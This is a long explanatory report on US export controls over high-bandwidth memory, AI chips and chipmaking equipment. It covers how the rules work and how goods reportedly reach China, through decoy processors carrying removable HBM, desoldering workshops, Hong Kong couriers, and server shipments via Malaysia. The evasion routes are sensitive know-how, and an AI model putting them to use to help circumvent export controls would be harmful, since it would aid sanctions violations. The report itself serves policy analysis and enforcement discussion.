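# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory, AI chips and chipmaking equipment: diversion to China through third countries and the licensing of chip plants in China

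## What does the United States restrict, and how do its rules reach goods made elsewhere?

The United States restricts the sale to China of the processors that train and run AI models, the fast memory that sits beside those processors, and the machines that make both. The controls on processors and machines date from October 2022, and those on memory from December 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these controls as part of its general export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

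Few of these goods are made in the United States. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a Taiwanese company makes most of the AI chips, and Dutch and Japanese companies build many of the chipmaking machines. The United States therefore claims authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad and sell to other foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states that the controls aim to keep US technology from helping China make advanced chips for its military, weapons programmes and mass surveillance.

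### The memory beside the processor

An AI chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can compute on them. If a language model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the chip has to read all of them to produce each word of an answer, memory that delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second limits that answer to ten words a second. Doubling the processor's computing power would not raise that limit. Operators recover some of the lost capacity by using each read of the parameters to serve many users, but a chip with slow memory still spends much of its time idle. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994 because processors were improving far faster than memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

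The industry uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to move data between memory and processor faster. Ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, sit apart from the processor and exchange data with it across a circuit board through fairly narrow channels. An HBM maker stacks several memory dies (bare pieces of silicon circuitry), joins them with electrical connections that run vertically through the silicon, and puts a logic die at the bottom to manage the data traffic. A packaging company then places the stack right beside the processor on a shared base. The short distance allows many more parallel data lines and reduces power use. One AI chip carries several stacks; Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight. According to AI Frontiers, HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

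SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), counted in wafers. The leading Chinese maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was producing second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what Korean firms first made in 2016. It was reportedly developing a third generation, some three to four years behind the leaders. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese firms could make about 7 million units in 2026, enough for roughly 600,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, but calls the estimate highly uncertain. The essay describes the units as dies, but its chip total is correct only if they are finished stacks, with eight stacks per chip and 70% of the chips working. If they are single dies, the number of chips is several times smaller.

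Memory and processors come from different production lines and are joined only during packaging, so a government can cut off one without the other. BIS restricted HBM in 2024, when Chinese companies could design AI processors and have some of them made in China but relied on imported HBM for those processors.

### From control-list entry to licence

An exporter first checks the item against BIS's list of controlled goods. Each entry has a code and a description of the models it covers, usually defined by a technical measure.

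| Goods | Main entries | What BIS measures | Where a shipment needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3A090, paragraphs a and b | Computing power, and computing power per square millimetre of silicon | Country Group D:5, Macau and a wider set of countries that BIS enlarged in November 2026 |
| HBM | 3A090, paragraph c | Data rate per square millimetre | Country Group D:5 and Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | 3B001, 3B002 and related entries | What the machine can do | Country Group D:5 and Macau; for some lesser machines, only certain listed companies |

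Total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, which is one of the thresholds for control. Equipment entries are more like engineering specifications. One covers machines that etch the deep holes for HBM's vertical connections if they remove more than 7 microns of silicon a minute, keep the depth even to within 2% across the wafer, and cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

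The rules also depend on destination. Country Group D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but they name Macau separately.

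A shipment that clears the destination test can still need a licence because of its end use, or what the buyer will do with it. The main example is equipment for a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips. BIS used to define advanced memory by the spacing of its circuitry, with the threshold at 18 nanometres. Manufacturers could stay within that limit and still gain density by stacking dies, as HBM does. Since December 2024 a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

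US rules also restrict who may receive controlled goods. Organisations on the Entity List cannot receive them without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The list covers only the organisations it names, so their subsidiaries are not automatically included. BIS issued a rule extending it to companies majority-owned by listed firms, but suspended the rule in November 2025, for a planned year, as part of trade talks with Beijing. For HBM, the 2024 rule also takes the recipient's nationality into account. A Chinese company's plant in Malaysia needs a licence to receive HBM, while a Malaysian company's plant there does not.

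When an exporter needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer, item and use without presuming either answer. Some applications receive a presumption of approval, which for HBM applies to companies in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. The policy also affects whether exporters apply. When BIS moved some AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in 2026, it expected the change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year. A few foreign-owned plants in China long avoided the licensing process through a standing permission called validated end-user status.

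### One stack from Korea

A country's export law ordinarily covers goods made there and sent abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made in other countries with American technology, software or equipment.

SK Hynix, a Korean company, makes HBM stacks at its factory in Icheon, South Korea, but some of the machines that etch and coat the wafers come from American suppliers such as Applied Materials or Lam Research. Under the EAR, such a machine can be a "major component" of the plant, and it is itself the direct product of US technology. The plant's output can therefore fall under US control. BIS thinks almost every chip factory meets this condition. In its 2024 equipment rules, it presumes that any integrated circuit, from any country, has passed through at least one such tool.

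The other condition is where the stack is going and who it is for. If SK Hynix sells it to a Chinese chip designer in Shenzhen, the stack is subject to the EAR, SK Hynix needs an American licence, and BIS presumes denial. If the stack goes to a plant in China that belongs to a Korean or American company, the seller still needs a licence, but BIS presumes approval. A sale to a packaging company in Taiwan faces no licence requirement based on destination.

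If the Taiwanese firm then re-exports the loose stack to Shenzhen, it needs the licence that SK Hynix would have needed, although neither the firm nor the goods are American. If it first joins the stack to a processor in one package, the HBM entry no longer applies and the finished chip is subject to the limits for AI chips.

Much of this depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. A Korean manufacturer that ships to Taiwan in good faith has needed no licence, whatever the buyer does afterwards. BIS tries to narrow this gap by publishing a list of "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before going ahead. One is an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor that has no factory to put it in.

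In December 2024 BIS added two more foreign direct product rules, both for equipment. One covers specified machines bound for Country Group D:5 or Macau. The other covers a longer list of machines when certain companies on the Entity List are involved in the transaction. A machine can fall under either rule simply because it contains a chip made with American tools. Since every modern machine contains chips, AI Frontiers concludes that the two rules effectively capture the whole supply chain outside China. However, a large exemption lets companies in 33 listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, generally ship from home without an American licence, on the theory that their own governments will control the same machines. South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list. The HBM rule has no such exemption.

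### The density limit

Paragraph c of entry 3A090 controls HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack comes in one. Any DRAM that exceeds this figure counts as HBM, whatever its label and even if it follows no industry standard. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a designer could get round a bandwidth limit by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

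By the Bureau of Industry and Security's own account the threshold caught every HBM stack then in production. Checking this takes a bandwidth and a footprint. Bandwidths are easy to find and footprints less so; The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* complained at the time that nobody outside knew which areas BIS had used. Approximate figures are good enough. A stack of HBM2E, the type on many AI chips around 2020, has 1,024 data lines that each carry 3.6 gigabits a second, or about 460 gigabytes a second in all. On a footprint of about 110 square millimetres:

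460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2 GB/s per mm²

HBM3E, two steps newer, delivers about 1,200 gigabytes a second from about 121 square millimetres:

1,200 ÷ 121 ≈ 9.9 GB/s per mm²

An error in the footprints would hardly matter. For its bandwidth density to fall to the limit, the HBM2E stack would have to cover 230 square millimetres, twice its real size, and the HBM3E stack would have to cover 600.

BIS made the rule effective on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with the HBM part until 31 December. Huawei and other Chinese buyers reportedly obtained 7 million HBM units from Samsung that month, in addition to the 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had acquired during the nine months in which Washington had signalled that a rule was coming. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks per chip, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips, before any losses in packaging. If the reports are right,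 Chinese buyers obtained about as many units in those four weeks as AI Frontiers expects Chinese makers to produce in all of 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows memory above the threshold to be shipped without a licence if its density is below 3.3 GB/s per mm². Neither stack worked out above qualifies, but an older HBM2 stack, with 256 GB/s on about 92 mm², would, at 2.8 GB/s per mm². The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries that includes South Korea, with no parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors and Chinese facilities that make advanced-node chips may not take part, nor may middlemen other than the packaging site's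 own freight and customs agents.

A packaging site whose owner is American or from a partner country confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the memory seller, who compares the number of stacks inside them with the number shipped. A gap of more than 1% is a red flag, and the seller must report to BIS if it cannot explain the gap within 60 days. In both cases, the finished chip must stay within the limits for AI chips unless a separate temporary licence covers the work. That licence lets foreign-owned sites in China continue assembling and testing HBM for customers elsewhere, and under the 2024 text it expires on 31 December 2026.

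### What China may buy

Until January 2026, licence applications to export leading AI chips to Chinese data centres faced a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the change into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on 15 January. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the old threshold of 4,800 (TechCrunch's calculation, in The Vanguard USA, puts 750 H200s at 12 million). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin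 chips remain barred.

To get that review, the seller must certify that the computing power it has sent to China and Macau in a given product does not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product since launch. The cap rises only while Americans keep buying the chip, and they may stop as it ages. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample there and confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

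The remaining requirements are checks on the customer. The Chinese buyer describes how it screens its own users and guards its building, and the seller passes this to BIS with a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. No military user may have the chips or reach them over a network. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give a trained model's parameters to anyone not named in the application. The laboratory can verify what a chip is, but BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the seller to know who uses it in China. BIS does say it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit.

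The concession covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial of licences to send the same chip to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A Taiwanese factory makes the H200, so each chip has to enter the United States, incurring a 25% tariff, and pass its test before leaving again, according to Reuters reporting in the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* describes the 25% as a share of revenue that the January rule requires. The rule contains no such term, so the tariff is the better account.

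Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that, as of May 2026, BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, including 272,000 to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The figures come from licensing data that a House committee released in November. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips while it was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List and does not block a licence. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and received approval for 75,000.

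Deliveries lagged far behind approvals because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic processors, was holding the chips back. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China began to admit some chips in August under its own import licences, as James (2026) described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

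On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, after $2.4 billion of such sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason. The day before, BIS had issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The permission to sell the H200 appears to remain in place. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, an Indian Express article that covers both events, still lists the H200 and the weaker H20 as chips that Nvidia may sell to vetted Chinese firms.

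About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure published in the Financial Express. US rules already treat those chips as being in China. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

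## How does restricted memory reach China attached to other chips?

BIS controls HBM sold on its own by its bandwidth density, but it controls a package containing both HBM and a processor by the processor's computing power. Traders exploit this by attaching Korean memory to weak processors and exporting the pair as an ordinary chip. Workshops in China then remove the memory and sell it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described one such supply chain in Taiwan in April 2025. On 2 November 2026, the technology news site The Information reported a similar trade in newer memory through several Asian countries and Hong Kong.

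### The "dominant function" condition

The exclusion is in a technical note to paragraph c of entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2024 that paragraph c does not cover a chip that combines HBM and logic in one package "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Such a chip needs a licence for China only if its processor reaches the limits for AI chips, or if the buyer or the intended use is restricted. Paragraph c still covers HBM permanently attached to a logic die that acts only as a control interface for the memory.

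BIS was worried about stand-alone HBM, which Chinese companies could build into their own AI processors. It thought the existing limits on finished chips were enough for HBM already inside them, which is reasonable as long as nobody removes the memory.

Whether a package with a deliberately weak processor meets the condition depends on what "dominant" means, and BIS's explanation gives no way to measure it. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* argues that processing can hardly be dominant in a package whose value is almost entirely in its memory. But value is an awkward test, because HBM makes up about half the production cost of a genuine AI chip, and a shortage can raise that share.

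A more useful test is what the chip does when switched on. A package fails the condition if its processor does not work. A die that merely passes data to and from the memory falls under BIS's exception for control interfaces. A slow but working processor is harder to judge, because its exporter can say that it does nothing but process and that the memory is there to serve it. An investigator could counter that the processor has no customers, that the package holds far more memory than the processor could use, or that the assembly was designed to be taken apart. A package with all of those features probably fails too, but BIS had not commented publicly on the trade when TechRadar reported on it.

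The same physical package can therefore cross a border in quite different legal positions:

- **Lawful export.** A company sells a modest processor with HBM to a Chinese buyer who means to use it as a processor. No licence is necessary. If a later owner strips out the memory, the loose stack comes back under paragraph c. BIS requires a licence for transfers of HBM within China and counts a change of end user as a transfer, so the later owner who sells the stack breaks US rules even though the exporter did not.
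- **Misclassified export.** The exporter declares a decoy as a processor when processing is not its dominant function. The paperwork looks normal, but the shipment needed a licence that BIS would presumably have refused. The EAR also forbid transactions made with the intent to evade them, so an exporter who knows the plan gains little from a clever classification.
- **Smuggling.** Someone carries the goods over a border without declaring them, and their classification makes no difference.

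The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping controlled memory there without a license already breaks US rules. Carrying it on to Shenzhen in a suitcase evades mainland customs and leaves no record of the buyer. The suitcases are some reason to doubt that the packages qualify for the exclusion, because qualifying packages could go by ordinary freight. The traders may only be avoiding Chinese taxes, though. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* calls the packages legal exports in its headline, which accepts the traders' classification too readily.

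### The Taiwanese chain of 2025

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2025) named the companies involved in the earlier scheme. CoAsia Electronics, the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips for other companies. Faraday had the packaging company SPIL package the memory with a cheap logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie believed the packages were made to come apart easily.

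Their public evidence was mainly CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in 2025, just after the HBM controls took effect. The increase is consistent with their account, but it does not identify the final buyers or show that anyone removed the memory.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." The dealers who spoke to The Information in 2026 describe workshops that do this, with heavy losses. If the dealers are telling the truth, Wang was wrong, but that would not prove that anyone desoldered HBM from Faraday's packages. TechRadar gives no reply from CoAsia or SPIL.

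SemiAnalysis was inconsistent about the law. In April it called the shipments technically allowed, but in September *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described the same products as non-functional chips with HBM. If the later description is right, the exports were misclassified, because processing cannot be the dominant function of a chip that does not work.

By then SemiAnalysis thought the flow had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal after it disclosed the scheme privately in late January and publicly in April. It added that smuggling might continue from other sources. In February 2026 AI Frontiers reported that the breach was apparently contained but warned that the incentive remained. The revenue figures could at most show that these companies had stopped, and any other firm with a packaging contract could run the same scheme.

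### The trade reported in November 2026

The Information describes a chip-design firm owned by a man who used to work in the Korean chip industry. The firm's processors are too weak for data centres, but they give it a reason to order large amounts of top-grade HBM. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to the processors. The firm declares the packages under the processors' classification and ships them to Hong Kong. Couriers and daily commuters then take them to Shenzhen in luggage and car boots.

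According to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*, alleged accomplices run the Shenzhen workshops, where they heat the packages, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks warp or crack in the process. Most of the surviving stacks go to customers of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

A Shenzhen broker in his early twenties told The Information that a stack of HBM3E now sells for about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. He had worked at a chip company, where he met people who could divert memory from the supply chains of Samsung and SK Hynix. According to SBS, a Korean broadcaster, he sees the work as a contribution to his country.

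At $4,000 a stack, traders can ruin many stacks and still recover what they paid for the memory. A 36-gigabyte stack, the size on Nvidia's B300, would cost $540 at $15 a gigabyte, which the research group Epoch AI calls a very conservative price. A workshop that paid $540 a stack and ruined six out of every seven would still take in $4,000 for every $3,780 it spent on memory. The real purchase price is probably higher, and the traders also have to pay couriers and packagers. But even if each stack cost $2,000, the workshop could ruin nearly half of them and still cover the cost of the memory.

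The profits have attracted other operators. The man with the design firm said that several now use his route, which makes detection more likely, and that he plans to sell most of his stake in the company in 2027.

All of this comes from anonymous dealers, whose motives are mixed because brokers gain from talk of scarcity and high prices. TechRadar notes that the report names no companies and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) repeats Korean customs figures on illegal chip exports, but these do not list HBM separately. Still, the method closely matches what SemiAnalysis described eighteen months earlier, and the demand is well documented.

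Decoy processors are only one source of restricted memory. The same Russian article cites The Information's finding that brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia cards and surplus stock from manufacturers that cancelled or cut back projects. A seller of surplus inside China doesn't need a packaging company or a cover story about a processor.

SK Hynix told SBS that it follows American and Korean export law and that its sales to Huawei ended in 2020, when the US restrictions began. TechRadar found no comment from Samsung in the coverage it reviewed. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, earlier reported that both companies said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions, but it is a weak source for a corporate statement. No evidence has emerged that either company sells to Huawei directly. Their denials don't rule out the reported trade, in which the manufacturer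 sells to a chip-design firm or a distributor. SBS illustrates the risk for the Korean companies with the case of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. After a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, the United States investigated TSMC and later ordered it to stop supplying AI chips to China.

### Why Huawei's customers need the memory

Huawei got through 2024 and 2025 largely on foreign memory bought before the HBM rule took effect. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report that The Jakarta Post ran in August 2024, covered the buying as it happened. It named Tencent and a chip start-up called Haawking among the purchasers and also mentioned satellite manufacturers.

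Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of the stockpile's 13 million stacks to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers or routes. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung. It values the 7 million that arrived in the final month at over $1 billion, or roughly $150 a stack. Most of those were HBM2E, so the comparison with HBM3E at $4,000 is loose, but it gives a rough idea of how much the controls and the shortage have raised prices.

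The stockpile could supply memory for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors, or about 1.1 million if only 70% of the packaged chips work. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 of these processors in 2025, which alone would use 5.2 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Chips built from Huawei's stockpile would contain older memory, so the teardown does not establish smuggling after December 2024. It also does not show that the original sales were lawful. SemiAnalysis says Samsung's Chinese customers funnelled memory to Huawei, which was under US restrictions well before BIS controlled HBM itself.

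Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, using memory from several places:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
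| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's two 950 models reflect the shortage of HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, where slow memory matters less, and reserved the HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

The last row would represent a business worth $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion if each of the 80,000 950DTs takes six to eight stacks, or 480,000 to 640,000 stacks in total, at $4,000 each. But Epoch AI derived its number from a model of Huawei's supply, not from any count of smuggled goods, and describes the precise mix as uncertain.

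Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will rely heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and that they should find the memory themselves, according to The Information's sources. This leaves the customers with the expense and much of the legal risk. Huawei plans to release the chip in early 2027 and says it will be twice as powerful as its current ones.

At $4,000 a stack and six to eight stacks per chip, the memory alone costs $24,000 to $32,000. Huawei's suggested price for a complete Ascend 950DT is about $37,000, after an increase because of memory costs. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the price of the previous-generation 910C board, including memory, has risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 yuan, or roughly $16,000. A customer could therefore pay more for six loose stacks of HBM3E than for a whole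 910C board.

Smuggling more memory would let Huawei produce much more computing power, but still far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei's output of computing power would rise about elevenfold but reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte. Black-market prices for a 36-gigabyte stack in late 2026 work out to about $110 a gigabyte.

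### How much HBM China makes

Smuggled stacks will lose some of their value if CXMT can produce enough good HBM. According to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, CXMT delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025 and planned mass production for 2026.

Forecasts of CXMT's HBM production differ widely. The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported in February 2026 that CXMT would devote about 60,000 wafers, a fifth of its planned capacity, to HBM3, with Huawei as the first customer (박, 2026, *거대 자본과 인력 앞세운 中, 반도체 시장서도 韓 맹추격*). The article gives these as annual figures, but its total matches the monthly capacity that SemiAnalysis reports for CXMT. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis data, projects that CXMT will reach only 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished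 chip, so much of that growth will not raise Huawei's chip output until 2027.

AI Frontiers expects Chinese makers to produce 7 million memory units in 2026, enough for about 600,000 working chips if the units are finished stacks. If they are single dies, with eight to a stack, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips. SemiAnalysis forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips covers only Huawei, which Epoch assumes gets three-quarters of CXMT's output. AI Frontiers' number is therefore high if it counts stacks and low if it counts dies, and about 250,000 to 300,000 chips looks like the safer guess.

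CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities and plans to expand significantly in 2027, TrendForce reports, while two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, are testing it with their processors. The Information found that yields remain low and that CXMT is still three to five years behind the leading producers, according to The Investor, a Korean business publication. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, but the equipment does not guarantee good yields.

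The Chinese government has acted as though memory is the main constraint. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM. It did not ask for more access to TSMC or for advanced lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

### What would stop the decoys

BIS has some of the legal tools it needs. It could publish guidance on what "dominant function" means and apply it to packages with conspicuously weak processors. A numerical test, such as a limit on memory bandwidth relative to computing power, would be easier to enforce but would also catch legitimate products. Chips that generate answers from language models need a lot of bandwidth for each calculation, so it may make sense to pair fast memory with a modest processor. The first product to use HBM, in 2015, was an AMD graphics chip mainly for video games. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that controlled HBM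 can end up in consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI.

Controlling every package that contains HBM would close the gap more fully. But a packaging company with a harmless product for a Chinese customer would have to wait for a licence or lose the order, and BIS would have to examine many more applications to find the few decoys.

AI Frontiers proposes a lighter measure: BIS would issue red-flag guidance telling chipmakers and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) to look out for HBM packaged so that it can easily be removed later. The packager is well placed to notice this because it sees the design and does the assembly. An honest company would have to do an engineering review and ask the customer some questions, and might have to delay the order while it waits for answers. Because a dishonest company could claim to have seen nothing odd, AI Frontiers also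 recommends that BIS investigate the Taiwanese and Korean firms involved and punish any that knowingly broke the rules.

Counting stacks would do much less. The licence exception for HBM already requires some sellers to check that the number of stacks in the finished chips matches the number they shipped, and BIS expected only ten reports a year from it. A decoy passes this check because all its stacks are still in the package when the packager counts them. The exception also requires the chip's designer to buy the memory directly, but that would not help either, because in The Information's account the smuggler is the designer.

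A rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has a similar gap. It requires chip manufacturers and OSATs to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that one way to overcome the presumption is for a manufacturer that packaged the chip outside China to attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for packages without HBM. BIS was looking for powerful processors passed off as weak ones, so a decoy chip easily meets the limit because it really is weak.

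Chip designers can instead apply to BIS for approved status, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026. BIS scrutinizes designers that apply, as The Information's story suggests it should. But a firm whose chips pass the transistor test does not need to apply. BIS gave packagers further duties in November 2026.

The paperwork for a decoy processor can look ordinary, so the best evidence may come from people who work on the decoys. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers out of violators' penalties. The rewards would cost honest packagers almost nothing. Many people in the reported trade could claim one, from the engineers who design the useless processors to the commuters who carry them over the border.

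## How do AI servers reach China through Malaysia, Singapore and other hubs?

AI chips usually cross borders inside servers. One of the largest, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that one was in a Shanghai data centre, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. Heavy equipment can travel as ordinary freight if its paperwork looks right. The paperwork often does look right, because the goods go first to a country where the buyer may lawfully have them.

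### Where each route breaks the law

A trader who files a false declaration about what a shipment contains or who will use it normally commits an offence in the country of filing, whether or not American rules cover the goods. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers allegedly declared as electronic components. Singapore has charged four people and four companies over alleged lies to server suppliers about the end user.

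A shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025 is more ambiguous. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings for storage servers, but gave the product code for computing servers. They cost $264,108 apiece, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. That is too much for a chassis but within the range for a server with Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. The shipment was worth $11 million, so it held about 42 units. The mismatch is a good reason to inspect the shipment, but it does not prove what the shipment contained.

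In an onward sale, a real company abroad buys the servers and then sends them to China. The first sale may be lawful if the seller had no reason to suspect the servers would go there, but the buyer breaks US rules by re-exporting them without a licence. If the buyer describes the goods truthfully, the country from which they are re-exported may have no law against the shipment. Singapore, for instance, does not enforce unilateral US export controls.

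A Chinese company can also buy servers through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Malaysia. The sale breaks US rules if the seller has no licence, even if all the paperwork is accurate and the servers never leave Malaysia.

Other buyers can use shell companies to hide a Chinese parent, so that the seller does not realise it needs a licence. They can also hide the chips among many other products in a large contract. Chinese universities have bought restricted chips this way, but in those cases export controls were probably breached earlier, when somebody brought the chips into China.

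### The rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's chips into servers, shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample. Its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said that Gigabyte had obtained all the export permits it needed and had signed an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. BIS did not then require a licence for sales to non-Chinese buyers in Malaysia, so the permits were presumably Taiwanese.

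The rack next appears in Chinese loan documents, as collateral that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The documents, which went to Chinese regulators in November 2026, list the rack's location as a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project and include a serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which returned Gigabyte's name and a model name that matched the GB300 NVL72.

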